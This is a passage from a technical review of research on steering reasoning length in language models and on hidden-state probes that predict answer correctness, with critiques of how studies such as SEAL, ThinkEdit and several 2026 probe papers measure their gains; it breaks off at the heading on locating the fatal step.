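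All five models improved on AIME, but the researchers tried several positive steering strengths and don't say how they chose the one they report for each model. If they had tested only one strength, gains in all five models would be unlikely unless steering had an effect. But picking the best of several noisy results would produce gains in most models even if steering did nothing.

### Steering on easy questions

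Shortening the reasoning seems to have little effect on accuracy for easy questions. Sheng and colleagues applied negative steering to the easiest problems in MATH-500 and to 100 questions from MMLU. The models used far fewer tokens and kept about the same accuracy, although 100 questions are too few to rule out a loss of two or three percentage points.

In one example, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B computes 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … + 99 − 100. Without steering, it writes 2,253 tokens and arrives at −50 by three methods. With steering, it groups the terms into 50 pairs worth −1 each and gives the answer. The unsteered response is verbose overthinking, and here the steering removes only repetition.

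### The end-of-reasoning marker

A model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and a higher score means a higher probability. In R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, negative steering raised the score of the marker that ends the reasoning, and positive steering lowered it. The scores of randomly chosen tokens changed much less. Steering therefore affects length at least partly by changing the chance that the trace ends at any given point.

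To test whether changing this score alone would have the same effect as steering, Sheng and colleagues multiplied it by a constant. With a factor of 0.8, accuracy on MATH-500 fell to almost zero in all five models, and traces ran much longer. With a factor of 2, accuracy fell from 92.2% to 56.2% in R1-Distill-Qwen-7B but changed little in the other models. They conclude that the change in the marker's score results from the model's planning rather than causing it.

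Multiplying the marker's logit is a poor way to test this, because the zero point of the logit scale is arbitrary. Adding the same constant to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged but can change a logit's sign, and the sign determines whether doubling the logit makes the token more or less likely. Adding a small constant to the marker's logit would be a fairer comparison with steering.

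Sheng and colleagues also report that positive steering raises the scores of words such as "Wait", which would mean more re-checking. But the reported increase for "Wait" is less than one ten-millionth, far too small to affect what the model writes.

### When shorter output is more accurate

Lugoloobi and Russell steered Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on MATH-500 using the weights of their probe for the human-rated difficulty of AMC problems. Steering towards "easy" shortened the output and raised accuracy on problems of every predicted difficulty, with the largest gains at the strongest setting. Steering towards "hard" lengthened the output and mostly lowered accuracy on medium and hard problems.

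Part of the gain came from ending repetition loops. In one problem, n positive numbers have a sum of 96, their squares a sum of 144 and their cubes a sum of 216. Both without steering and when steered towards "hard", the model repeats one word fragment until it reaches the token limit. When steered towards "easy", it gives the correct answer, n = 64. The steered model also writes more Python code in general, so the vector changes the style of the solutions as well as their length.

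Both studies can be right because accuracy depends on two quantities:

accuracy = f · a,

where f is the share of attempts that finish with an answer and a is the accuracy of those attempts. Suppose a small model finishes 75% of its attempts and gets 86% of those right, for an accuracy of 64.5%. If steering raises f to 95% and lowers a to 80%, accuracy rises to 76%. A stronger model might start with f = 98% and a = 94%, or 92.1% overall. If steering raises f to 100% but lowers a to 88%, accuracy falls to 88%.

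Sheng and colleagues' results include an example of the first kind. On LiveCodeBench problems that ask what a program will output, R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B scored 8.7% with an average of 4,682 tokens. Steering it to 1,972 tokens raised its score to 26.3%, and steering it to 10,482 tokens lowered it to 0.8%. The researchers found that this model tended to stop following the instructions in very long traces and sometimes hit the token limit. The four larger models all did worse on the same task with the strongest negative steering.

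The two studies also used different kinds of vector. Sheng and colleagues added a difference between averages, while Lugoloobi and Russell added a probe's weights. These vectors can point in different directions, and adding a probe's weights can change something besides difficulty even if the probe reads difficulty accurately. Suppose a hidden state has two numbers, h_1 = d + t and h_2 = t, where d is the difficulty and t depends on the topic. The weights w = (1, −1) recover d exactly. If topics are balanced, the average difference between problems one unit of difficulty apart is r = (1, 0). Adding r raises d by 1 and leaves t unchanged, but adding w raises d by 2 and lowers t by 1.

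Lugoloobi and Russell tested only one model, which was not trained to write long reasoning traces. They report no results from steering with random vectors, which might also have ended some of the loops. The example offers a little evidence against this, since steering towards "hard" did not end that loop.

### Traces that are too short

In *ThinkEdit*, Sun, Yan and Weng (2025) built a vector by comparing long and short reasoning traces from distilled DeepSeek models' responses to 1,000 GSM8K problems. Long traces had more than 1,000 tokens and short ones fewer than 100. The researchers averaged the hidden states over all the reasoning tokens in each trace, then took the difference between the two groups' averages.

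Adding this vector at every layer changed trace length as expected in models with 1.5, 8 and 14 billion parameters. Shorter reasoning lowered accuracy in all three. Longer reasoning raised the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on GSM8K by about 10 points but lowered the smallest model's by about as much. Longer reasoning did not consistently help on the hardest MATH problems.

Of these directions, this one comes closest to representing length alone, but it also reflects other properties. Problems that lead to more than 1,000 tokens are probably harder than those that lead to fewer than 100, and the longer traces probably include more re-checking.

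Sun and colleagues then used the direction to change the models' weights permanently. For every attention head, they measured how strongly its average output in short traces pointed in the "short" direction. The heads with the highest values were mainly in the middle layers. In the top 2% of heads, they replaced the output matrix W with

W′ = W(I − vvᵀ),

where v is the length direction scaled to a length of 1 and I is the identity matrix. This removes the part of the head's output that lies along v and keeps the rest. If v = (0, 1), an output of (3, −4) becomes (3, 0). An output of (3, 4) also becomes (3, 0), so these heads can no longer push towards longer reasoning either.

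The edit changed 0.1% of the parameters. On GSM8K, accuracy rose from 79.2% to 83.3% for the smallest model, from 82.3% to 89.0% for the 8-billion-parameter model, and from 90.8% to 93.5% for the largest. On the hardest MATH problems, accuracy changed by between −0.5 and +0.9 points.

Accuracy rose by an average of 2.4 points over all 15 combinations of model and benchmark. Nearly half of that gain comes from the smallest model on elementary mathematics questions from MMLU, where accuracy rose from 68.5% to 86.2%. Without that combination, the average gain is 1.3 points. On these questions, the original model sometimes gave its own answer instead of choosing one of the options, and the edited model did this less often.

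Overly short reasoning probably doesn't explain the improvement on GSM8K. Before the edit, the shortest fifth of the 8-billion-parameter model's traces were right 85.8% of the time, compared with 82.3% for all traces. After the edit, accuracy on the shortest fifth was 8.1 points higher, but the published figures imply that accuracy on the other four fifths also rose, by about 6.4 points.

The case for the edit is stronger on hard problems. On the hardest MATH problems, the shortest 5% of the same model's traces were right 78.6% of the time, compared with 85.5% overall. After the edit, the shortest 5% were right 95.6% of the time. The two groups may cover different problems, though, because the edit can change which traces are shortest.

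### Steering against re-checking

Several methods target re-checking instead of difficulty or length. *SEAL* (2025) sorts the paragraphs of a trace into steps that carry out the solution, checks of earlier work, and changes of approach. The sorting relies on words such as "wait", "verify" and "alternatively", according to *Reliable Control-Point Selection for Steering Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Zhuang, Yoo and colleagues, 2026). The steering vector is the average hidden state at the start of the checks and changes of approach, minus the average at the start of the other paragraphs. At paragraph breaks during generation, SEAL uses this vector to steer the model away from checks and changes of approach.

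The table shows SEAL's results on MATH-500, with token counts in brackets. The word penalty is a simpler method that makes the model less likely to write words associated with checking work or changing approach, without editing the hidden states.

| Method | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | QwQ-32B-Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 67.0% (4,526) | 85.8% (3,389) | 90.4% (2,113) |
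| Word penalty | 76.6% (3,340) | 87.4% (2,807) | not given |
| SEAL | 78.0% (3,154) | 89.4% (2,661) | 91.0% (1,716) |

SEAL used 19% to 30% fewer tokens and raised accuracy in all three models. The word penalty achieved most of the gain for the smallest model but less than half for the 7-billion-parameter model.

The 11-point gain for the smallest model depends on a low starting point. Without steering, Sheng and colleagues measured 82.8% for the same model on MATH-500, and Sun and colleagues measured 82.2%. Both are higher than SEAL's 78.0% with steering. As with early exit in LYNX, steering may mostly help the model complete attempts that would otherwise have failed to finish under less favourable settings.

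Zhuang and colleagues ran SEAL on this model with a limit of 4,096 tokens, always choosing the most probable next token. SEAL raised accuracy from 60.8% to 73.4%, while a prompt asking for less reflection instead raised it to 67.2%. A tight limit makes any method that shortens output look more accurate, because the model can finish more often.

They also questioned whether SEAL's keywords identify a real habit. They took 541 paragraph breaks followed by a keyword, cut the trace there, and let the model continue ten times. On average, the behaviour reappeared in only 16.7% of the continuations, and they classified 93.3% of the breaks as unstable. If the hidden state contains the signal δ only when the model is committed to re-checking, and this happens with probability p, then the average difference is approximately

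p̄ · δ + noise,

where p̄ is the average of p. At p̄ = 0.167, only a sixth of the signal remains. Scaling the vector back to a standard length does not help, because it enlarges the noise as well.

Zhuang and colleagues therefore kept only breaks where at least eight of the ten continuations reproduced the behaviour. They also removed directions associated with the questions' content. The resulting vector reached 78.4% under the same token limit.

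Vitenko obtained very different figures for Qwen3-1.7B. At breaks just before a paragraph with "Wait", 96.5% of new continuations again began by expressing doubt. The two studies used different models and also selected breaks differently, and a keyword like "verify" can appear in a paragraph that expresses no doubt. The instability may therefore come more from broad keyword lists than from re-checking itself.

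Other methods try to remove noise from the steering vector or change the examples used to build it. *Don't Overthink It* (2025), a survey, describes Manifold Steering, which limits the intervention to a small set of directions associated with overthinking to remove noise. *Activation Steering for Chain-of-Thought Compression* (2025) builds its vector by comparing a model's own wordy solutions with concise ones written by GPT-4o, so the vector encodes writing style and perhaps also differences between the two models. *Beyond Prompt Engineering* (2025) builds its vector from a single pair of long and short traces and reports that it can lengthen or shorten traces while maintaining accuracy.

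### Comparisons with random vectors and simple instructions

Vitenko includes controls that most of these studies lack. The method uses two auxiliary models, one that describes a hidden state in words and one that rebuilds a hidden state from such a description. Vitenko took 35 points in one trace where Qwen3-1.7B was about to express doubt, and in each description replaced the prediction of what would come next with a sentence that continues the solution. The steering vector is the average difference between the states rebuilt from the edited descriptions and those rebuilt from the originals.

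A first test applied single edits at a low strength. Just before a "Wait" paragraph, an edit towards continuing reduced how often the model's continuation began with doubt from 96.5% to 74.2%, while a random vector of the same length reduced it to 94.1%. Before ordinary paragraphs, an edit towards doubt raised the rate from 8.8% to 35.1%, while the rate with a random vector was 6.5%. This is good causal evidence that the edited information influences what the model writes next.

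The next table compares methods for shortening whole traces on MATH-500, where the model's accuracy was 91.2% without intervention. The method in the second row uses the difference between the average hidden states before ordinary paragraphs and before "Wait" paragraphs. A negative saving means longer output.

| Method | Tokens saved | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Vector from edited descriptions | 31.3% | −3.05 |
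| Difference between averages | 20.1% | −1.45 |
| Instruction to be concise | 23.9% | −1.75 |
| Random vectors | −7.6% to −5.2% | 0.00 to +0.35 |

Random vectors lengthened the traces by 5% to 8%, so a large disturbance alone cannot explain why steering shortened them. Longer traces, such as those Sheng and colleagues found when steering with positive values, are therefore weaker evidence than shorter ones unless the researchers also test random vectors.

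Simply instructing the model to solve the problem concisely worked about as well as steering with the difference between averages, and it requires no access to hidden states. On the full GSM8K test, the vector from edited descriptions reduced token use by 45.8% and lowered accuracy by 0.8 points, while the instruction reduced token use by 34.9% with no clear change in accuracy.

Vitenko also tested SEAL on 400 other MATH problems, where it saved 18.6% of the tokens and lowered accuracy by 1.75 points. The model already scored 91.4% on these problems, so SEAL had few unfinished attempts to help complete. This fits the explanation that SEAL's large gain in the original study came from such attempts. DEER, which stops the reasoning early instead of steering it, saved 37.6% of the tokens and lowered accuracy by 2.9 points.

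Removing expressions of doubt can shorten traces by very different amounts. In a test on 150 questions, Vitenko's two vectors each removed about 90% of the paragraphs that expressed doubt, but one shortened the median trace by 55% and the other by only 27%. Blocking the words that express doubt does not reliably stop the model from checking, since in one example it kept checking in Chinese.

Steering away from doubt lowers accuracy more on harder problems. On MATH-500, the vector from edited descriptions left accuracy unchanged for the easiest level and lowered it by 8.2 points for the hardest. On 128 competition problems, Qwen3-1.7B lost 7.0 points, and larger models, including one with 235 billion parameters, lost between 3.2 and 5.6. Steering probably removed some necessary checks, but other side effects may have contributed to these losses. At full strength, the smallest model switched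 into Chinese in 37% of its attempts at the competition problems.

A fixed vector steers with the same strength whether or not a problem needs more reasoning. *Efficient Reasoning via Constrained Optimization in Latent Space* (2026) warns that steering away from overthinking without a defined target can lead to too little reasoning. It proposes steering toward the region of hidden states typical of efficient reasoning steps.

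Another option is to delay the steering. Vitenko let the model reason until four forced answers in a row agreed, then applied the vector from edited descriptions. This removed 75% of the remaining reasoning and changed accuracy by −0.3 points (95% interval −3.2 to 2.7) compared with letting the model continue normally.

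## What hidden states add to the visible text

Steering tests whether a model uses the information in its hidden states. For someone who only wants to predict errors, the hidden states need to contain information that the question, the written reasoning and the token probabilities don't already provide. A high AUROC does not show that they do, because a probe can achieve one by recognising hard questions.

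### Difficulty in disguise

Suppose a model attempts 100 easy questions and 100 hard ones, once each. It solves 95% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones, for 125 correct answers and 75 incorrect ones. A score based only on difficulty group would be 0.95 for every easy question and 0.30 for every hard one. To calculate its AUROC, we compare each correct answer with each incorrect one, which makes 125 × 75 = 9,375 pairs.

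| Correct answer | Incorrect answer | Number of pairs | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy question | Hard question | 95 × 70 = 6,650 | Right |
| Easy question | Easy question | 95 × 5 = 475 | Tie |
| Hard question | Hard question | 30 × 70 = 2,100 | Tie |
| Hard question | Easy question | 30 × 5 = 150 | Wrong |

With ties counted as half, the AUROC is (6,650 + 2,575/2) / 9,375, or about 0.85. The score uses no information about any particular trace. It is also perfectly calibrated, so a low calibration error does not rule out this explanation either.

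A score like this can help decide which questions to send to a stronger model, but it can't be used to identify which of two attempts at the same question is going wrong. In *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters for agents, which are language models that use tools to carry out tasks over many steps. Across 80,036 attempts at coding tasks, a model's failure rate on its other attempts at a task predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.945. Among attempts at the same task, early monitors scored only 0.50 to 0.55, and probes on hidden states were also weak. When the researchers replayed recorded attempts under a fixed token budget, stopping unpromising ones helped only once the within-task AUROC reached about 0.84 to 0.93.

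### Baselines and statistical controls

The simplest control is a second predictor that uses only the text. Yuan and colleagues trained a word-count classifier on the first reasoning step of Qwen2.5-3B, and it reached an AUROC of 0.59, compared with 0.79 for their probe. They interpret the difference as information that the model conceals. But the hidden state at the end of that step also reflects the question, which the classifier was not given, so a classifier given both the question and the step would be a fairer comparison.

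Even a good text baseline leaves open whether the two predictors contain the same information. A more informative test trains one predictor on the baseline's features alone and another on those features plus the hidden states, then compares them on the same questions:

gain = AUROC(baseline + hidden states) − AUROC(baseline).

*Confidence Without Cause* (2026) recommends this comparison as the default. Its probes predict whether a model is sensitive to misleading shortcuts in physics problems, not whether an answer is correct. Adding hidden states to the combined baseline raised the AUROC from 0.705 to 0.772, with a 95% interval for the gain of −0.001 to 0.137. This gain probably overstates what hidden states add, because a predictor fitted to entropy alone reached 0.727, which is higher than the combined baseline.

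Bulut ran such a test for correctness, with the analysis fixed in advance. The baseline used the problem's difficulty level, topic and simple text features, along with the model's identity. Adding 15 summaries of token probabilities and hidden states over the first 512 tokens raised the AUROC from 0.83 to 0.85. The test covered 17 problems and two small models, and the interval for the gain ran from −0.054 to 0.167, so it could have missed a useful signal.

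Researchers can also remove known variables from a probe's output. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) does this with trace length, difficulty, problem source and features of the answer. The method converts the probe's probability p to log odds, predicts the log odds from these variables by regression, and keeps the remainder:

remainder = log(p / (1 − p)) − predicted log odds.

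If p is 0.90, the log odds are 2.2. If the regression predicts 1.7 for a short trace on an easy question, the remainder is 0.5. The researchers then measure how well such remainders separate correct from incorrect answers. This method removes only the influence of measured variables, and only the part of that influence that the regression can describe. It can also remove too much. If a trace is long because the attempt is going badly, removing the effect of length discards real information about that attempt.

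### Correct and incorrect attempts at the same question

Comparing correct and incorrect attempts at the same question holds difficulty constant without measuring it. *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (2026) attributes the difference between the AUROC over all questions and the within-question AUROC to ranking questions against each other.

That reading is only approximate, because the two figures cover different questions. The within-question figure excludes questions the model always solves or always fails. The remaining questions tend to be borderline, where the outcome may depend on luck and will be hard for any predictor to get right.

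Scores based on output probabilities, like those based on hidden states, can have a high overall AUROC even when they are weak at ranking traces from the same question. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) reports one output-probability score that ranked the correct trace above the incorrect one in 58% of pairs from the same question and 80% of pairs from different questions. About 99% of all pairs came from different questions, so the overall AUROC was 0.799 and barely reflected the 58% result.

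Yuan and colleagues' same-question results are also weaker than they state in the text. They write that wrong solutions scored 0.55 to 0.83 standard deviations higher than right ones, but the values in their table range from 0.13 for Qwen2.5-14B to 0.69 for Llama-3.1-8B, or AUROCs of roughly 0.54 to 0.69. Each value is based on 13 to 24 problems.

To show that hidden states add something to the visible text, a study needs to compare a probe with a good text reader on different attempts at the same question. Testing only the probe on these attempts is not enough, because one attempt may be visibly careless, and a reader could notice this as easily as the probe.

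### A looped model before it states an answer

Kirin's study of Ouro-RLTT comes closest to this. Ouro-RLTT is a looped language model that passes each token through the same 48 layers four times. The probe combined hidden states from three layers across all four passes, averaged over the tokens read so far.

In an earlier version of the experiment, the probe read everything up to the model's final-answer line. An audit of 1,557 answers found that 56% stated the correct conclusion before that line, so the probe could have been checking an answer instead of predicting one. Kirin therefore generated new logic puzzles, which ask whether a statement is true, false or unknown given some facts and rules. The probe read only the first 48 tokens of each response, and an automatic filter removed responses that had already stated an answer.

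Kirin used two sets of puzzles. The first had 599 puzzles, and its test results come from 412 answers to 165 of those puzzles; 45 of the answers were incorrect. The second had 1,164 harder puzzles, and its test results come from 735 answers, 59 of them incorrect. The same-question results come from 73 pairs of answers to 43 puzzles in the second set. The text readers in the table were given the puzzle and the same 48 tokens. DeBERTa and Qwen2.5-1.5B are language models that Kirin fine-tuned for this task.

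| Predictor | First set, all questions | Second set, all questions | Second set, same question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.515 | 0.530 | not given |
| Token probabilities and question features | not given | 0.681 | 0.52 |
| Word-based classifier (TF-IDF) | 0.641 | not given | 0.75 |
| DeBERTa | 0.770 | 0.701 | 0.719 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.552 | 0.651 | 0.616 |
| Hidden-state probe | 0.758 | 0.683 | 0.740 |
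| Probe, token probabilities and question features | not given | 0.734 | 0.69 |

On the first set, the probe scored 0.243 higher than token probabilities and also clearly beat the word-based classifier. Much of this advantage comes from difficulty. Puzzle length and the number of proof steps alone scored 0.686, higher than the word-based classifier, which shows that a weak text baseline can miss difficulty even when given the whole puzzle.

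Kirin tested this on the second set with an analysis fixed in advance. The question features were the puzzle's length, its proof depth, its numbers of variables, facts and rules, and which option was correct. When the baseline included these, hidden states added 0.053 (95% interval −0.006 to 0.109). The fall from 0.243 to 0.053 overstates the effect of the question features, because the puzzles and the labelling rule also changed. On the second set alone, the gain over token probabilities was 0.153.

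Kirin also changed how the features were combined. At first, Kirin compressed the 24,576 hidden-state values and the few baseline features together, which left the baseline features with almost no weight, so the first combined predictor was in effect just the probe. The corrected gain also depends on how the puzzles are divided for cross-validation. Kirin repeated the analysis with 31 different divisions, and the interval for the gain excluded zero in 16 of them.

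The same-question result is more reliable, since it stayed between 0.73 and 0.74 under all 31 divisions. But the word-based classifier scored 0.75 and DeBERTa 0.719, so the text contained about as much of this information as the probe found in the hidden states.

But the fine-tuned readers were not reliable. When Kirin relabelled the first set by each response's first stated answer instead of its last, DeBERTa's score fell from 0.770 to 0.523, while the probe's rose to 0.777. Kirin trained each reader with only one random seed, so an unlucky seed may explain some of the drop. The probe may still be the more convenient way to extract the information, even if it isn't the only way.

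Kirin also applied the same-question test to a probe trained to predict which option the model will choose. On 155 wrong responses, the probe predicted the correct option 70% of the time and the model's actual choice only 17% of the time. When two responses to the same puzzle ended in different options, it matched each response's own choice 54% of the time, indistinguishable from chance. The probe had apparently learned to predict the puzzle's solution rather than the model's choice. Without the same-question test, it would have seemed to predict the model's choice, because the two are the same in the many correct responses.

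The practical value of hidden states depends on what other information is available. Kirin built a baseline from the question features and the length, token probabilities and agreement of four finished responses to each puzzle. Adding the early probe to this baseline did not measurably improve decisions about which answers to trust. A separate probe on finished responses chose a correct one for 34 of 39 puzzles, compared with 23 expected by chance. A selector that used only length and format did so for 35, largely by avoiding responses with no usable answer.

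### Correctness and refusal in small models

Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, compared a probe for correctness with a probe for whether the model refuses to answer. Qwen3-1.7B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B were asked 784 factual questions about well-known facts, obscure facts and events after their training data ended. Qwen3-1.7B labeled every response, including its own, as correct, wrong or refused.

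The probe used the hidden state at the last token of the prompt. Kazei compared it with four baselines that used no hidden states, based on the question's words, simple features such as its length and any year it mentions, its subject area, and a human label for expected difficulty. Each row of the table gives the probe's accuracy for Qwen3-1.7B and the accuracy of the best baseline.

| Prediction | Questions | Best baseline | Probe | Difference (points) |
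|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct or not, all questions | 784 | 80.0% | 82.4% | +2.4 |
| Correct or not, older facts only | 296 | 81.8% | 84.8% | +3.0 |
| Correct or not, obscure older facts | 153 | 83.0% | 80.5% | −2.5 |
| Refused or wrong, all questions | 549 | 82.0% | 89.4% | +7.4 |
| Refused or wrong, recent events | 393 | 77.4% | 87.0% | +9.6 |

For this model, hidden states add at most 3 points over the visible text when predicting correctness, and clearly more when predicting refusal. Even the small gains are slightly overstated, because Kazei chose the best of 29 layers for the probe but only the best of four baselines.

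The pattern does not hold for all models. On balanced samples from two other sets of factual questions, PopQA and TriviaQA, hidden states improved the prediction of correctness by 24.9 and 21.3 points for Llama, compared with 4.4 and 9.6 for Qwen3-1.7B. Most of Llama's gain remained after Kazei removed the refusals. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 gained only 5.8 points on PopQA, so size does not explain the difference.

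These gains still concern how difficult a question is for a particular model. Each question has one prompt and only one answer, because the models always chose the most probable token. A probe on the prompt therefore cannot distinguish between attempts at the same question. The probe may be detecting that the model knows little about the person or film the question is about, which word counts would not reveal.

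### Whether a model must represent its own decisions

Kazei explains the contrast between refusal and correctness in Qwen3-1.7B by arguing that the hidden states must encode refusal because refusing is a decision the model makes. On this account, correctness also depends on the world, and the model can produce an answer without representing whether it is correct.

Nearly all of Qwen3-1.7B's refusals begin with words like "As of my knowledge cutoff". The model computes its first word directly from the last layer's state at the end of the prompt, so that state must contain the information needed to choose the word, but not necessarily a decision about the whole answer. When Kazei steered the model towards refusal on questions it had answered wrongly, the model nearly always began with a refusal phrase, but only about a third of the answers ended as refusals. Forcing the opening words without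 changing the hidden states had about the same effect.

A probe on the hidden states won't necessarily predict better than the text alone. Llama must encode its refusals as much as Qwen3-1.7B does, yet its probe beat the best baseline by only 2.2 points on Kazei's questions. Llama refused 97.5% of the recent questions it failed to answer correctly, so a predictor that sees the year in the question can already do well. The gain measures how much the hidden states add to the baseline, so a small gain doesn't mean they lack the information.

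The second half shows only that a model could lack a signal for correctness. Models may still represent something closely related, such as how familiar a topic is, and training can encourage this. Kazei points out that Llama 3's developers trained it to refuse questions that it tended to answer confidently but wrongly, while the published descriptions of Qwen3 and Gemma mention no such step. This step could plausibly explain Llama's larger gain, but the model families differ in many other ways. Testing the explanation would require training the same model with and without the step.

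None of these models wrote a long reasoning trace. Kazei switched off Qwen3's reasoning mode and limited answers to 64 tokens, so the results concern factual recall before the model has written anything. In a long trace, a model can solve a problem twice and compare the results. Its decision to continue may then depend on whether they agree, which is evidence about correctness. Kazei's argument is no reason to expect a weak signal there. Ouro-RLTT reasons before it answers, but Kirin limited its responses to 448 tokens and read only the first 48, which come long before most of the checking and correction that a full trace can contain.

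## Errors that correctness probes miss

AUROC does not distinguish between kinds of wrong answers, but the best response to a wrong answer depends on how the attempt failed. Another attempt is worthwhile if the model was unlucky, but not if the problem is too hard for it. If a single bad step ruined an otherwise sound attempt, a system could resume from the point before that step. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, by Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues, tests whether probes can distinguish these cases and find the bad step.

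The study covers 144,000 traces from each of two Qwen3 models, one with 4 billion parameters (4B) and one with 8 billion (8B). Each model attempted nearly all of the 35,854 problems four times. Most of the problems came from the harder part of DeepMath. The final answer was wrong in 20% of the 4B traces and 17% of the 8B traces.

### Rollouts and recoverable traces

A rollout is a continuation that the model generates from a given prefix. Unlike a forced answer, it lets the model keep reasoning. Researchers generate several rollouts from the same prefix and use the fraction that end in the correct answer to estimate the model's chance of success from that prefix. In an example from *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024), two of three rollouts are correct, so the estimate is 0.67.

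Subhnil and colleagues divided each trace into steps of at least 400 tokens and generated rollouts from about 60% of the steps. With p_t for the success rate at step t and T for the last step, they define the best rate still to come as

V_t = max(p_t, p_{t+1}, …, p_T).

A wrong trace counts as lost at the first step where V_t is 0.1 or less. Suppose 16 rollouts from each of five prefixes give the following results, where step 0 is the problem before any reasoning.

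| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct rollouts out of 16 | 8 | 4 | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Success rate p_t | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.0625 | 0 |
| Best rate still to come V_t | 0.50 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.0625 | 0 |

The trace is lost at step 3, its fatal step. The dip at step 1 does not count because the success rate rises again at step 2, and it would not count even if all 16 rollouts from step 1 had failed. One rollout from step 3 succeeded, but the trace still counts as lost because the researchers set the threshold above 1/16 so that a single lucky rollout would not be enough.

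This definition divides wrong traces into three kinds. A trace is out of reach if V_0 is already 0.1 or less, so no prefix offered a realistic chance. It is lost partway if V_t falls to 0.1 or less at a later step. It is recoverable throughout if V_t never falls that low, so the model could still have found the right answer near the end. In the 8B model, about 53% of the wrong traces were out of reach, 38% were lost partway and 9% were recoverable throughout. In the 4B model, the shares were 56%, 39% and 5%.

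Some of the traces labeled "out of reach" may come from problems the model could solve with a higher token limit. The original traces could run to about 16,000 tokens, but each rollout stopped at 4,096, so a rollout from the beginning of a hard problem may run out of tokens before it reaches an answer.

A second attempt can also help when a trace goes wrong partway through. For about 72% of such traces from the 8B model, at least one other attempt at the same problem was correct.

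### Miss rates by kind of error

The study's main probe, the confidence probe, is a small four-layer transformer. It reads hidden states from layers 23 and 24 of the Qwen3 model, one position per step, and estimates the probability that the final answer is correct. Its AUROC was 0.81 for both the 4B and 8B models. A classifier that used only eleven text features, such as the frequency of backtracking sentences and the position of the final answer, reached 0.78 for the 4B model and 0.77 for the 8B model.

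The probe's lead was about 0.036, below the 0.05 that the researchers had set beforehand as the minimum to count as evidence of information in the hidden states. Adding the probe's score to the eleven text features did raise their AUROC by about 0.04, so the score contains information those features lack, though a stronger text-based predictor might have found it too.

A wrong trace counts as missed if, at the end of the trace, the probe gives a probability of at least 0.5 that the answer is correct. The table shows the share of each kind of wrong trace that the probe missed.

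| Kind of wrong trace | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Out of reach | 71.7% | 79.7% |
| Lost partway | 71.4% | 81.5% |
| Recoverable throughout | 49.0% | 46.6% |

The overall level of these figures depends heavily on the cutoff. Correct traces from the 8B model outnumber wrong ones by almost five to one, so a calibrated score falls below the 0.5 cutoff only when the hidden states look nearly five times as typical of wrong traces as of correct ones. Few errors are that obvious, and the probe missed about 78% of wrong 8B traces. A higher cutoff would catch more errors of every kind, but it would also flag more correct traces as wrong.

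The difference between the kinds of trace does not depend on the cutoff. If we compare an 8B trace that was lost partway with one that was recoverable throughout, the probe gives the lost trace the higher score 76% of the time. For the 4B model, it does so 67% of the time.

One plausible reason is that by the end of a lost trace, the model has usually settled on a wrong answer. Nearly every rollout from the last steps fails, and the text may read like a finished solution. When a trace is still recoverable at the end, some rollouts succeed and others fail, and the probe could be detecting that the model has not settled on an answer. The study does not test this explanation.

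Other properties of the traces explain much of the gap between the two kinds. When the researchers controlled for trace length, answer position, problem difficulty and V_0, the gap fell from 35 to 12.5 percentage points for the 8B model and from 22 to 3.7 points for the 4B model. They had set 8 points as the smallest effect worth counting, so only the 8B result qualifies. V_0 explains little of the 8B gap, which stayed between 34 and 39 points among traces with similar V_0 values.

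Subhnil and colleagues did not measure which kinds of error the text classifier misses, so the pattern may be common to all predictors of correctness, including those that don't use hidden states.

### Calibration overall and by kind of error

The confidence probe was well calibrated, with a calibration error of 0.014 for the 4B model and 0.024 for the 8B model. A probe can be this well calibrated and still miss most errors of one kind.

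| Probe's score | Traces | Correct | Wrong, lost partway | Wrong, recoverable throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 900 | 810 | 80 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 100 | 20 | 20 | 60 |

Exactly 90% of the first group and 20% of the second are correct, so the calibration error is zero. With a cutoff of 0.5, the probe misses 80 of the 100 traces that were lost partway but only 10 of the 70 that were recoverable. Calibration depends on how many traces in each row are correct, so dividing the wrong ones differently between the last two columns wouldn't change it.

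*Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (2024) describes how a model's confidence scores can be correct on average but too high for some topics, such as academic citations, and too low for others, such as the capitals of US states. It proposes calibrating the scores within many groups of questions as well as overall.

Developers cannot directly calibrate a probe within each kind of error. Every trace in the "lost partway" group is wrong, for example, so the only calibrated score for the group is zero, and nobody can assign a new trace to it without knowing the correct answer. Developers can calibrate within groups they can identify in advance, such as topics or ranges of trace length, but measuring the miss rate for each kind of error still requires a separate test with rollouts.

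### A probe with the opposite ordering

The high scores for lost traces do not show that these traces look correct in the hidden states. Ordinary correctness training gives every wrong trace the same label, so the probe is not trained to separate one kind from another. Its score for each kind depends on how closely that kind resembles correct traces.

Subhnil and colleagues trained a second probe on the same layers, using rollout success rates as labels for wrong traces. It scored the lost trace higher in only 40% of the 8B pairs and 36% of the 4B pairs, reversing the first probe's ordering. Its AUROC for predicting correctness was about 0.025 lower than the first probe's.

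The new labels probably caused the reversal. By definition, a trace that was recoverable throughout has a success rate above 0.1 at its last tested prefix, and a lost trace does not, so training on these labels pushes the probe to score recoverable traces higher. However, the two probes also differed in which steps they could process together, how much weight each step received and how long training lasted. Training the first probe's design on the second probe's labels would show how much the labels contributed.

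Another probe, trained only on the success rates of traces that were not out of reach, separated the two kinds of wrong trace with an AUROC of 0.91, so the hidden states distinguish them by the end. The researchers did not run a text baseline for this comparison, and a reader might also be able to tell the two kinds apart by whether a trace ends with a settled answer.

### Locating the fatal step

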